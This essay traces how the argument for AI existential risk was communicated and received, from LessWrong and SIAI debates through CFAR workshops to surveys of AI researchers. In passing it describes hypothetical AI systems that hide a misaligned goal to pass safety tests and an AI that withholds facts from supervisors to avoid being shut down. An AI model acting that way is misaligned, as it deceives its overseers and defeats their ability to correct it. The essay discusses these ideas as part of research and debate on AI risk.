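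Another participant objected that a democracy cannot ignore 95% of its citizens, since they choose the president, and the president can start a nuclear war. He believed that 46% of Americans thought the Earth was 6,000 years old, and he wanted somebody to work on that. His point about power is stronger than his remedy. Voters can defer to people they trust on AI as they do on other subjects, so there is no need to change their view of the Earth's age first. Nobody in the exchange had a specific law in mind for them to support, which made it easier to leave them out. (MIRI reversed its own priorities in the 2020s and began to address the public.)

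### When every sceptic has missed the point

A group that dismisses the people it fails to convince can become unable to tell when it is wrong. In the quarrel of August 2010, for example, XiXiDu, a LessWrong member who had asked whether he was just supposed to believe SIAI, brought up Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with links to SIAI. Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's publications and the Sequences but was not persuaded. XiXiDu asked who could grasp the argument if people like Goertzel weren't clever enough.

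One answer was that Goertzel believed in psychic phenomena, so his disagreement was not strong evidence of anything. Another member objected that the same trick could be used to dismiss any unconventional thinker on any subject. Someone else argued that it means a lot when a competent expert who tends to accept new ideas is still not convinced by one.

The answer about psychic phenomena makes some sense, because poor judgement on one question is a reason to expect poor judgement on others. But the sceptics at multifoliaterose's graduate school had reasoned the same way about Yudkowsky. They had heard him say one thing they couldn't believe, and they trusted him less on everything else. Anyone who accepts the inference against Goertzel has to accept it against Yudkowsky too, so the people Yudkowsky put off were not being irrational. They just hadn't seen the work that might have made up for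 the remark.

Suppose SIAI's supporters believe that any competent person who hears the argument will accept it, and they judge competence by whether the person accepts it. They will then treat every convert as evidence for the argument and every sceptic as evidence that most people can't follow it, so no reaction can count against it. If they expect 95% of listeners to reject a sound argument and 97% to reject an unsound one, a rejection lowers the odds that the argument is sound by only about 2%. An acceptance raises those odds by two thirds, because 5% of listeners would accept a sound argument and only 3% an unsound one.

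Reasoning like this can be correct. Most people would reject a true theorem in advanced mathematics if it sounded odd enough, and mathematicians would be right to ignore them. But the percentages must be based on something other than the reactions themselves. Rivals can check a mathematician's proof line by line, and mathematicians generally agree on who is competent to check it before they know the verdict. SIAI's supporters could have done something similar by naming in advance the people outside their circle whose judgement they would accept.

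The complaint that a critic hadn't read enough raises the same difficulty, though it was sometimes fair. In a later LessWrong argument, a critic ridiculed Yudkowsky's theory of right action after reading one essay of about 7,000 words that summarized it. Members told him that the answers to his objections were in the thirty or so posts before it. He retorted that Yudkowsky dismissed philosophers all the time, and asked whether Yudkowsky had read even one book by each of them. Another participant pointed out that nobody has to read every page of an obvious crank's website before dismissing it, which is true but only helps people who can already tell who is a crank.

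In that argument, a defender of the theory also conceded that even among people who read the whole series, half misunderstand it. It also came out that only 23% of LessWrong members in a survey said they had read nearly all of the Sequences. If people must finish the Sequences before they may object, then most LessWrong members are not qualified to object or to agree.

### What outsiders could go by

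One member responded to XiXiDu's doubts by advising him to "level up first". The member couldn't evaluate physics research, so he accepted that he couldn't tell which of it was correct and didn't try to work it out from how physicists argued. That attitude is workable for someone who has no decision to make, but XiXiDu asked his critics to imagine a politician who has no time to study and must decide now whether to fund an AI project, with or without extra precautions. The experts tell the politician that there is no danger, while a fringe group says that the experts are wrong and humanity's survival is at stake. XiXiDu asked whether the politician should read the Sequences and forget the matter if they didn't convince him, or simply trust the fringe group.

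People who can't check an argument themselves usually look for signs that someone competent has. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* thought SIAI had an image problem because it did without such checks. The commenter said that people who study epidemics have to satisfy reviewers and win government grants, so their ideas face hard criticism before the public hears them, which improves their public relations. The commenter also found it odd that an organisation worried about AI was not in close touch with university computer scientists.

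SIAI could not offer the kind of proof that an ordinary charity can. multifoliaterose shared GiveWell's assumption that, without good evidence to the contrary, a charity falls well short of its promises. A LessWrong member replied that a tuberculosis charity can measure how much it reduces the disease per dollar, whereas SIAI can't measure how much safer it has made the world. Nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project's value in cities destroyed per year while it was still under way. But anyone working on a distant and speculative danger can make the same excuse, including those who are achieving nothing. Another member warned that people with such a cause have no fixed point for correcting their biases, and so run a great risk of overrating it.

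Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell, was the sort of outsider the dispute was about. By 2010 he had said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. Yudkowsky's manner had evidently not put him off the subject. He published his long critique of SIAI in May 2012 after discounting his doubts for years, so nobody could plausibly call him inattentive.

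Muehlhauser commented on the draft that SIAI had never answered some of the complaints in clear writing. Critics accused of not understanding cannot fairly be blamed for missing an answer that nobody has written down. Karnofsky counted the comment strongly in SIAI's favour, because an organisation that admits a problem is more likely to fix it. An outsider needs no mathematics to judge how people respond to criticism, but their response is a better guide to whether their organisation is well run than to whether it is right about AI.

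Muehlhauser then wrote that SIAI was making comprehensive changes. In his full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he said he mostly wanted to explain his views to a broad audience, but also to Karnofsky, whom he called intelligent and capable of changing his mind about big things. If he had held the position attributed to Vassar, he would have had little reason to write for either.

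He had also been asking how SIAI could seem less arrogant. In the discussion of *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012), members considered which achievements would impress people outside LessWrong. One observed that the Harry Potter story and the Sequences impress only those who have read them, while papers in a mainstream journal raise an author's standing even with people who never read them. Busy officials and donors need a sign of credibility that they can recognize without reading the work.

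A reply under *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* pointed out that after ten years SIAI could not show visitors a single article in a peer-reviewed journal. The writer didn't think SIAI had lost anything intellectually, and estimated that it was almost a decade ahead of academic work on the ethics of machines, but outsiders had no way to check that estimate. People also kept asking why nobody could just tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and to find the answer they had to read hundreds of pages full of unfamiliar terms, scattered over two websites. The writer was working on a short guide to that question, with references and in ordinary academic language.

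## 2012 to 2026: workshops in reasoning and the evidence that they widen the audience

Anna Salamon, who had worked at SIAI since 2008, tried to teach people how to follow the case for AI risk while SIAI's supporters argued about listeners who would not. Her project began in 2011, according to a New York Times article quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and Salamon volunteered to find a way to overcome this.

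SIAI held a week-long "minicamp" on reasoning that spring, a longer boot camp over the summer, and three more minicamps between May and July 2012. CFAR grew out of these camps and took its name in July 2012. It settled on four-day workshops, usually with about 30 participants, and held seven in 2013 and nine in 2014.

Much of what participants practised had to do with their work and daily lives. One technique, planning for obstacles, goes roughly like this for a programmer who means to read Carlsmith's long report on AI risk by the end of the month:

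1. She imagines that the month is over and the report is still unread, and asks herself whether this would surprise her. It wouldn't.
2. She looks for the likeliest reason, which is that she gets home tired and watches television.
3. She changes the plan by tying the reading to a definite moment: when she sits down on the morning train, she will open the report. Psychologists call a plan of this form an implementation intention.
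4. She imagines failing again. This time the likeliest reason is that her laptop is too awkward to use on the train, so she prints the report.
5. She repeats this until failure really would surprise her.

The technique may well get the report read, but it won't tell her whether Carlsmith's premises are true.

### Bayes and the argument about AI

Salamon also wanted CFAR to teach Bayes's rule. Years later she said she had thought it was necessary, or at least helpful, for understanding the argument about AI risk. The 2012 minicamps had included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR later dropped them, but she said AI risk remained a substantial motive for her. It affected whom she chose to admit and was one reason she tried to keep control of the organisation. Some of her colleagues did not share this motive, and how openly CFAR talked about it varied from year to year.

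To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems have a goal that their makers did not intend, and that all 1,000 take a safety test. Of the 800 systems with the intended goal, 95% pass, or 760. If the other 200 are good at hiding their goal, perhaps 80% of them pass too, or 160. A system that passes then has a 160 in 920 chance of having the wrong goal, or about 17%. Before the test the chance was 20%, so the makers have learned very little. If only 10% of the systems with the wrong goal passed, the chance would fall to 20 in 780, or under 3%.

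Somebody who has learned the rule knows to ask how often a faulty system would pass a test. That question matters for AI risk because a capable system might behave well in tests to avoid having its goal changed. But the rule can't be used to work out whether the right figure is 80% or 10%, and specialists disagree about it.

One reader told Salamon that she was wrong about the need for Bayesian reasoning. About 15 years earlier, when he knew nothing about it, he had accepted the whole argument after reading a short story about postage stamps. He didn't think intelligence mattered much either. He had talked with "really quite dim people" who got the point, and with many very clever people who couldn't say what was wrong with the argument but still couldn't take it seriously. He suspected that what mattered was a natural resistance to peer pressure, and suggested looking for people who already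 had it instead of trying to train everybody else.

His experience shows that at least one person accepted the argument without the training, but not that he judged it well, since someone who quickly accepts alarming arguments will accept both sound and unsound ones. He had reacted just as suddenly to Malthus and to overpopulation, and the best-known warnings about overpopulation predicted famines in the 1970s and 1980s that mostly did not happen.

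### The decision of December 2016

CFAR began to run special programmes on AI safety in about 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds research on AI safety, recommended $111,757 for one of them, a workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, according to the summary *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar 2016). One reason given in the summary is that even people with very high IQs have many biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement on alignment. CFAR was thus looking for the same readers as supporters of the narrow-audience view, but it did not think their intelligence was enough.

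In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote that AI safety was short of good thinking, especially in groups, and that the number of people who endorsed the cause mattered less. She therefore announced that CFAR would concentrate on the "relatively small sets of people" working on existential risk. She named AI students and researchers, members of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) who were choosing careers, and people enthusiastic about studying reasoning itself.

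This is mostly a claim about how much influence scientists and policymakers have. Salamon asked readers whether they would rather have poor reasoning skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them. She didn't say that other people were unable to learn.

She also promised that CFAR would spread skills and not its own opinions, because making AI safe is a research problem and nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others copied them. She called this "Brier-boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's forecasts are. In its simplest form it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. (Lower is better, as a commenter pointed out, so nobody should want to boost it.)

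Many supporters of CFAR disliked the change, including some who cared about AI. A lawyer who had attended a minicamp in 2011 made the most developed objection. He argued that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported this view. He added that the staff might never notice the mistake, because nobody can measure progress on AI risk as easily as global temperature.

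This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose instructors try 20 exercises, none of which has any real effect on participants' views about AI. By chance, participants will leave some sessions slightly more worried about AI and others slightly less. Instructors who are sure that good reasoning leads to worry will take an increase in worry as a sign that the exercise works, and keep that exercise. After a few rounds, they have a curriculum that seems to confirm what they believed. If some exercises did push people towards worry, those would be more likely to be kept.

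In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, posted nine days later, Salamon offered some safeguards. CFAR would give participants all the information they would want, even if it might lead them towards a conclusion the staff thought was wrong. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their views, and it would do nothing that would work less well if participants knew how it worked. The last safeguard is a good test, but CFAR's earlier years don't obviously pass it. An applicant before 2016 might not have known that AI risk influenced admissions. Salamon admitted that she had handled the matter badly with two colleagues who joined in 2012 to build an organisation with no favoured cause.

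The new focus could also shrink the audience. In a comment on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, someone who had enjoyed a workshop that May wrote that they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They fully supported teaching reasoning but were very sceptical about much of MIRI's work on AI. A course has to attract people like this to change anybody's mind.

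CFAR kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the fees. From 2018 it also ran workshops with MIRI for computer scientists, combining reasoning exercises with sessions on AI risk. According to Rice and Naik, there were eight such workshops in 2018 and many more in 2019.

### What changed in participants

CFAR tried to measure its effect from the start. In 2012 it randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants and used the other 17 as a control group. A year later it found no rise in income, happiness or exercise among those admitted, but it did find increases in their emotional stability and in their confidence that they could solve problems. With so few people and so many questions, the study could easily have missed real effects or produced chance ones. CFAR also interviewed participants about intellectual topics and scored their reasoning, but the scores were unreliable and it dropped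 the interviews.

Keys's later, larger *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' answers about a week before a workshop with their answers about a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year. The table gives some of the results. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

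| Measure | Change, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | No |

The participants seem to have become somewhat better organised and happier. Kuhn (2014) similarly reported, a year after his own workshop, that he had stopped forgetting appointments and leaving important tasks until the last minute. Keys argued that growing older was unlikely to explain the gains. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, an eighth of what he found, and participants who answered after a longer gap had not improved more than the others.

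A commenter under *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* observed that the biggest effects seemed to be on questions CFAR had written itself. Keys also worried that, because workshops teach that planning for obstacles is good, participants may afterwards claim to do it more often than they do.

The study provides much less evidence on whether participants judged arguments better. Keys wrote that it did not focus on the accuracy of their beliefs. He tested for four errors of reasoning, but he asked half the participants each question before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so that nobody would see it twice. This left too few answers. On three of the tests he couldn't detect the error even in the whole group, so he could not have detected an improvement.

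The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% got the puzzle right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

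Openness to ideas did not change either. Some LessWrong members had thought that this trait, more than ability, determined whether someone would hear out a strange claim. If they were right, the workshops did not measurably increase people's willingness to listen.

CFAR later changed the focus of its reports. Dan Keys explained that the 2017 impact report did not try to cover all of CFAR's measures and concentrated on what former participants were doing for the world. This is evidence about what the workshops achieved through their participants, but a person can take an important job in AI safety after a workshop without getting better at judging the argument for AI safety.

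### Who applied

Answers to the puzzle also show how different CFAR's participants were before they arrived. In the 2002 psychology study from which Keys took it, 14% of people answered correctly. The share was 29 percentage points higher among people who had been to a workshop, but 20 of those points were there before the first class, so CFAR can't be credited with the whole gap. LessWrong users, whether or not they had been to a workshop, did slightly better still, at 46%.

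CFAR also selected among its applicants. The first time it tried to measure its results, it admitted the 25 applicants it most wanted and compared them with people who had narrowly missed a place. Salamon conceded that this weakened the comparison.

Selection can make a course look more persuasive than it is. Suppose 40% of a course's graduates consider AI a serious danger, against 10% of the public. If 35% of applicants already thought so, the course accounts for at most 5 points, and some of those may come from making friends with people who worry about AI. CFAR's published results include no such comparison, so they can't show whether the workshops widened the audience for the argument or brought together people who were already inclined to accept it.

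A funder may consider the workshops successful even if every recruit arrived with the skills they later used. In 2016 Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, mainly because it believed that the workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It valued CFAR as a "talent pipeline" for work on AI risk, citing the founding of FLI, in which it thought the workshops had played a significant part, and a summer programme that found researchers for MIRI.

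Open Philanthropy also had doubts. It thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standard, and it saw a risk that the workshops would mainly attract people with no background in AI. It also set aside $120,000 for a summer programme with a very narrow audience of about 20 mathematically gifted teenagers.

The lawyer who objected to the 2016 decision accepted that CFAR's ideas helped awkward young engineers build a social life and get 10% to 20% more done. But he had expected clear thinking to produce many tycoons, professors, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would then attract everyone else. Someone replied that he was overlooking FLI. CFAR alumni had helped to run it, and one of its conferences had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. This is a fair argument for the value of the network, but it doesn't address the lawyer's objection, which was about the training.

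### Training and intelligence in other studies

Psychologists with no stake in the argument about AI have tested whether training improves judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session, either a computer game or a video, on common errors including anchoring and confirmation bias. The games reduced the errors by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or more months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. The difference is probably because the games gave players practice and personal feedback.

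These are larger improvements in reasoning than CFAR could show, and they came from much less teaching. But the tests closely resembled the lessons. A later experiment partly met this objection by giving business and other graduate students a case study without telling them it was connected to their training. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the answer that merely confirmed their first guess. Even so, someone with less confirmation bias won't necessarily worry more about AI.

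Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, tested whether training improved forecasts of real events. Volunteers in a tournament funded by the American intelligence services estimated the chances of events such as elections and military clashes. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened. In each of four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. Intelligence and practice also helped, each largely independently of the training.

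So both clever people and trained people forecast better, which supports part of the narrow-audience view and part of the case for teaching. But the tournament covered near events, and forecasters could practise because they soon learned whether they had been right, which nobody can do with human extinction. The most accurate forecasters from such tournaments have since estimated the danger from AI to be much lower than specialists in the subject have, so skill at forecasting doesn't automatically lead to SIAI's conclusion.

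Other research deals more directly with whether clever readers judge arguments fairly. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed studies of the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. In one, Americans read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. They were more willing to say that America should ban the car if it was German than that Germany should ban it if it was American. People who scored higher on tests of mental ability showed about as much of this bias as anyone else, though they tend to make fewer errors of some other kinds.

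If that holds for AI risk, choosing readers by IQ would produce an audience more likely to understand the argument, but no more likely to judge it fairly when it threatens something they believe or value, or when they already want it to be true.

A well-known experiment suggested that ability could even make matters worse. Kahan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

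| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have done harm, since 75% of those who used it got better, against 84% of those who did not. Most people see the 223 and conclude instead that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to get the right answer. Some participants saw the table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

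Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities and not in others. These participants did better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues inferred that such people use their skill selectively, doing the division only when the obvious answer displeases them.

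Later studies have not confirmed the part about numerical skill. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and did not find that people who were better with numbers were more polarised. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) gave their result in their title, *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. The safer reading is close to that of Stanovich, West and Toplak, that ability neither worsens this bias nor removes it. It would therefore be wrong to say that clever people are especially bad judges of arguments that threaten them.

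All these studies are about ordinary differences in ability. None required participants to follow a chain of unfamiliar steps as long as the one in Carlsmith's report, where a lack of ability might matter more.

### After 2020

By CFAR's count, 909 people had attended its workshops by July 2017. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected 1,000 readers to yield one useful helper, and five years of workshops had reached fewer than 1,000 people. Open Philanthropy made a last grant in February 2020 to cover about a year of running costs. The pandemic then stopped the workshops, and that autumn CFAR was trying out individual coaching instead. In 2025 it announced two pilot workshops, for that November and January 2026.

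The same year, a writer who had read Yudkowsky's essays since before LessWrong existed published a critical history of the movement. When the Sequences appeared, psychologists were reporting that tiny influences control behaviour, for instance that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Readers hoped that learning about these effects would give them control of their minds, but many of the findings failed to replicate. The writer judged that the Sequences had not made anybody noticeably more successful. By 2014, people who had been to CFAR routinely said that its main benefit was the company of other attendees.

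Anchoring, one of the errors on Yudkowsky's list, survived the collapse. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a set of well-known experiments in 36 groups of people and found that anchoring was at least as strong as the original studies had reported. The 2025 critic still thought that people could improve their judgement in less dramatic ways, such as asking themselves whether they dislike an idea only because it is weird. The critic's best example was a hiring method used by many organisations in the movement, in which applicants do a three-hour task and somebody marks it without knowing who did it. This keeps the marker from favouring friends and requires no training in reasoning.

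## 2013 to 2026: how AI researchers responded to the arguments

While CFAR tried to train new readers, MIRI looked for people who already had the technical training. It had sold its annual public conference by the start of 2013, and that year Muehlhauser announced that it would put most of its effort into mathematics. MIRI invited mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops, where some of them worked on the difficulty with Löb's theorem that Yudkowsky had worked on in 2011.

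Muehlhauser wanted to turn philosophical questions about safe AI into mathematical ones and eventually into engineering. This also helped with recruitment, because a mathematician can work on a proof about machines that rewrite themselves without believing that anybody will build one. Outsiders could also check the proofs. But a proof covers only the idealised reasoner it describes, and most progress in AI by then came from trained neural networks, where such theorems were hard to apply. Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review MIRI's research and had strong reservations about it, but still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016.

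The case for starting with researchers rested mostly on their influence. They build AI systems, so they can make those systems safer without waiting for a law. An official who hears a warning about AI will probably ask a computer science professor about it, and will drop the subject if the professor calls it science fiction. Voters also had little to demand in 2013, because nobody had a safety method that a government could require. Newspapers often illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator, which annoyed the researchers whose help MIRI wanted.

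### *Superintelligence* and its readers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine better than people at improving AI might become far more capable in a short time, and that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He warns that a machine with the wrong goal may pass safety tests while it is weak and misbehave once nobody can stop it. He writes in the preface that he had imagined an earlier version of himself as the reader, and that this audience might prove "a narrow demographic".

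*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and its readers included several wealthy people. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it too. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

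In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people signed an open letter, published at about that time, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave FLI $10 million, and that summer FLI divided about $7 million among 37 research teams. This was a great success compared with 2010, when SIAI had few contacts in university computer science.

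The letter said that AI systems must do what people want them to do, which hardly any engineer would dispute, but it did not say that AI might cause extinction. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed it and has argued against the extinction claim ever since. The signatures therefore show that researchers would support work on safety, but they are weak evidence of what those researchers thought of Bostrom's argument. Eight more years passed before many leading researchers signed a statement that mentioned extinction.

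Altman and Musk drew a different conclusion from the danger. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. That December they and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit lab intended to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Within seven years it had released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race.

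Their reasoning had a premise that *Superintelligence* does not supply:

1. Advanced AI could destroy humanity.
2. Somebody will build it whatever we do.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. So we should build it first.

The book supports the first claim, but it also warns that competing teams may neglect safety to win. If five groups each accept the second and third claims about themselves, there are five competitors where there might have been one. SIAI had reasoned much the same way in 2000, when it hoped to build a self-improving AI before nanotechnology could kill everyone.

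It is hard to say how much of this the book caused. Musk had invested in the AI company DeepMind and worried about AI before he read the book, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 gave him another motive. Neural networks were also becoming profitable, so a rival to Google would probably have appeared anyway. Altman gave Yudkowsky some of the credit in a February 2023 tweet, which said he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is AI that matches people at nearly everything). Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he also said specifically that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

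Persuading this elite also produced safety research that nobody else was funding, so OpenAI's history doesn't prove that persuading them was a mistake. It shows that ten powerful people can all accept the danger and still respond in opposite ways. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

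Palisade Research, a non-profit group, published interviews that month with twelve current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the existential risk from AI at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about half and thought the companies could stop on their own. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, so they don't represent laboratory staff in general.

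### Putting the arguments to researchers

Early in 2022 Vael Gates, a researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from researchers who had published conference papers. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly capable systems may not pursue exactly what their designers intend, and that such systems would have reasons to avoid being switched off. To illustrate the second, Gates asked them to imagine an AI that runs a company and has to send reports to human supervisors. The AI might leave out facts that would make the supervisors shut it down.

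Researchers disagreed about both arguments. Those who rejected the second often said that designers would not give a machine such a goal, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. They were objecting to particular steps, so they had evidently followed the argument at least that far. Five or six months after the interview, about half of those who answered a follow-up said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who found the interview interesting may have been more likely to answer, and a lasting effect does not necessarily mean that they became more worried.

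In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight articles and talks making the case for AI existential risk to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three major machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. The opening posts of *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, came first, followed by Gates's talk about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, who studies language models. A talk by Carlsmith on his argument from power-seeking came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment might be hard. People in the effective altruism movement, however, tended to like both the talk and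 the essay. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they asked for empirical evidence.

Steinhardt's posts discuss this difference in taste. As Field quotes him, researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and expect some of them to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that today's systems could not confirm. Carlsmith's talk takes the philosophical approach, so an engineer may understand every sentence of it and still think it a poor way to learn about machines.

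One reader pointed out that the researchers' favourite texts contained the least about existential risk. If so, the ranking may show which claims researchers find acceptable more than which explanations they can follow. An introduction that leaves out the alarming conclusion can score well without persuading anyone of it, and Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text changed people's views of the risk.

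The details of the ranking are also uncertain. Steinhardt's text averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's averaged 5.4, and another reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Everyone received the texts in the same order, with the authors' names attached, so fatigue and reputation may have affected the scores. A third reader objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed better presentation, although many of the written answers came from people who knew the basic ideas and did not accept them.

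Both studies came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They show how researchers reacted when the subject was still remote from their daily work, and we can't infer from these results how the same people would react now.

### Familiarity and concern

Field used transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews to write the statements for his survey of 111 experts. Participants said how far they agreed with each statement and how well they knew certain terms. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, compared with 23% for "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 47% for "the alignment problem".

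The answers fell into two loose clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. People in the second expected systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they usually knew more of the safety terms. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

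Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. His data fit this, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Differences in familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

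A correlation also doesn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Someone who learns the argument may start to worry, but someone who already worries may read about AI safety and pick up the vocabulary. A job in AI safety can also explain both, because it requires knowing the terms and attracts people who are worried. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample, mostly from the fellowship programme in which he did the study.

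A small group like this can strongly affect the correlation, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people rate their familiarity from 0 to 4 and their belief that the risks are overstated from 1 to 5. Ten are safety researchers, who average 4 for familiarity and 1.5 for belief. The other 90 average 1 and 3.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1 on each scale, and their two answers are uncorrelated. The correlation for all 100 is still about −0.3, slightly stronger than the one Field found.

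An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned participants to read either a short passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people were left by the final part of the survey, about 22 per group. The experiment therefore shows only that a few pages did not have a large effect, not that explanation fails to persuade.

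The questions about terms also understate how many people accept the ideas. While 51% of participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, far fewer knew the name for this idea.

### Four surveys since 2016

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading conferences. It kept most questions the same (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the answers can show a trend. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The latest survey ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, gives them in detail.

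For the main question, researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

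The median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. This can easily happen when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 45 of 100 researchers say 1%, ten say 5% and 45 say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If six of the ten change their answer to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.3 points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but most had not doubled their estimates.

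Their expectations about timing changed more. Researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for an even chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In the latest round, however, the corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2098. The two questions sound almost alike, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers have no settled forecast.

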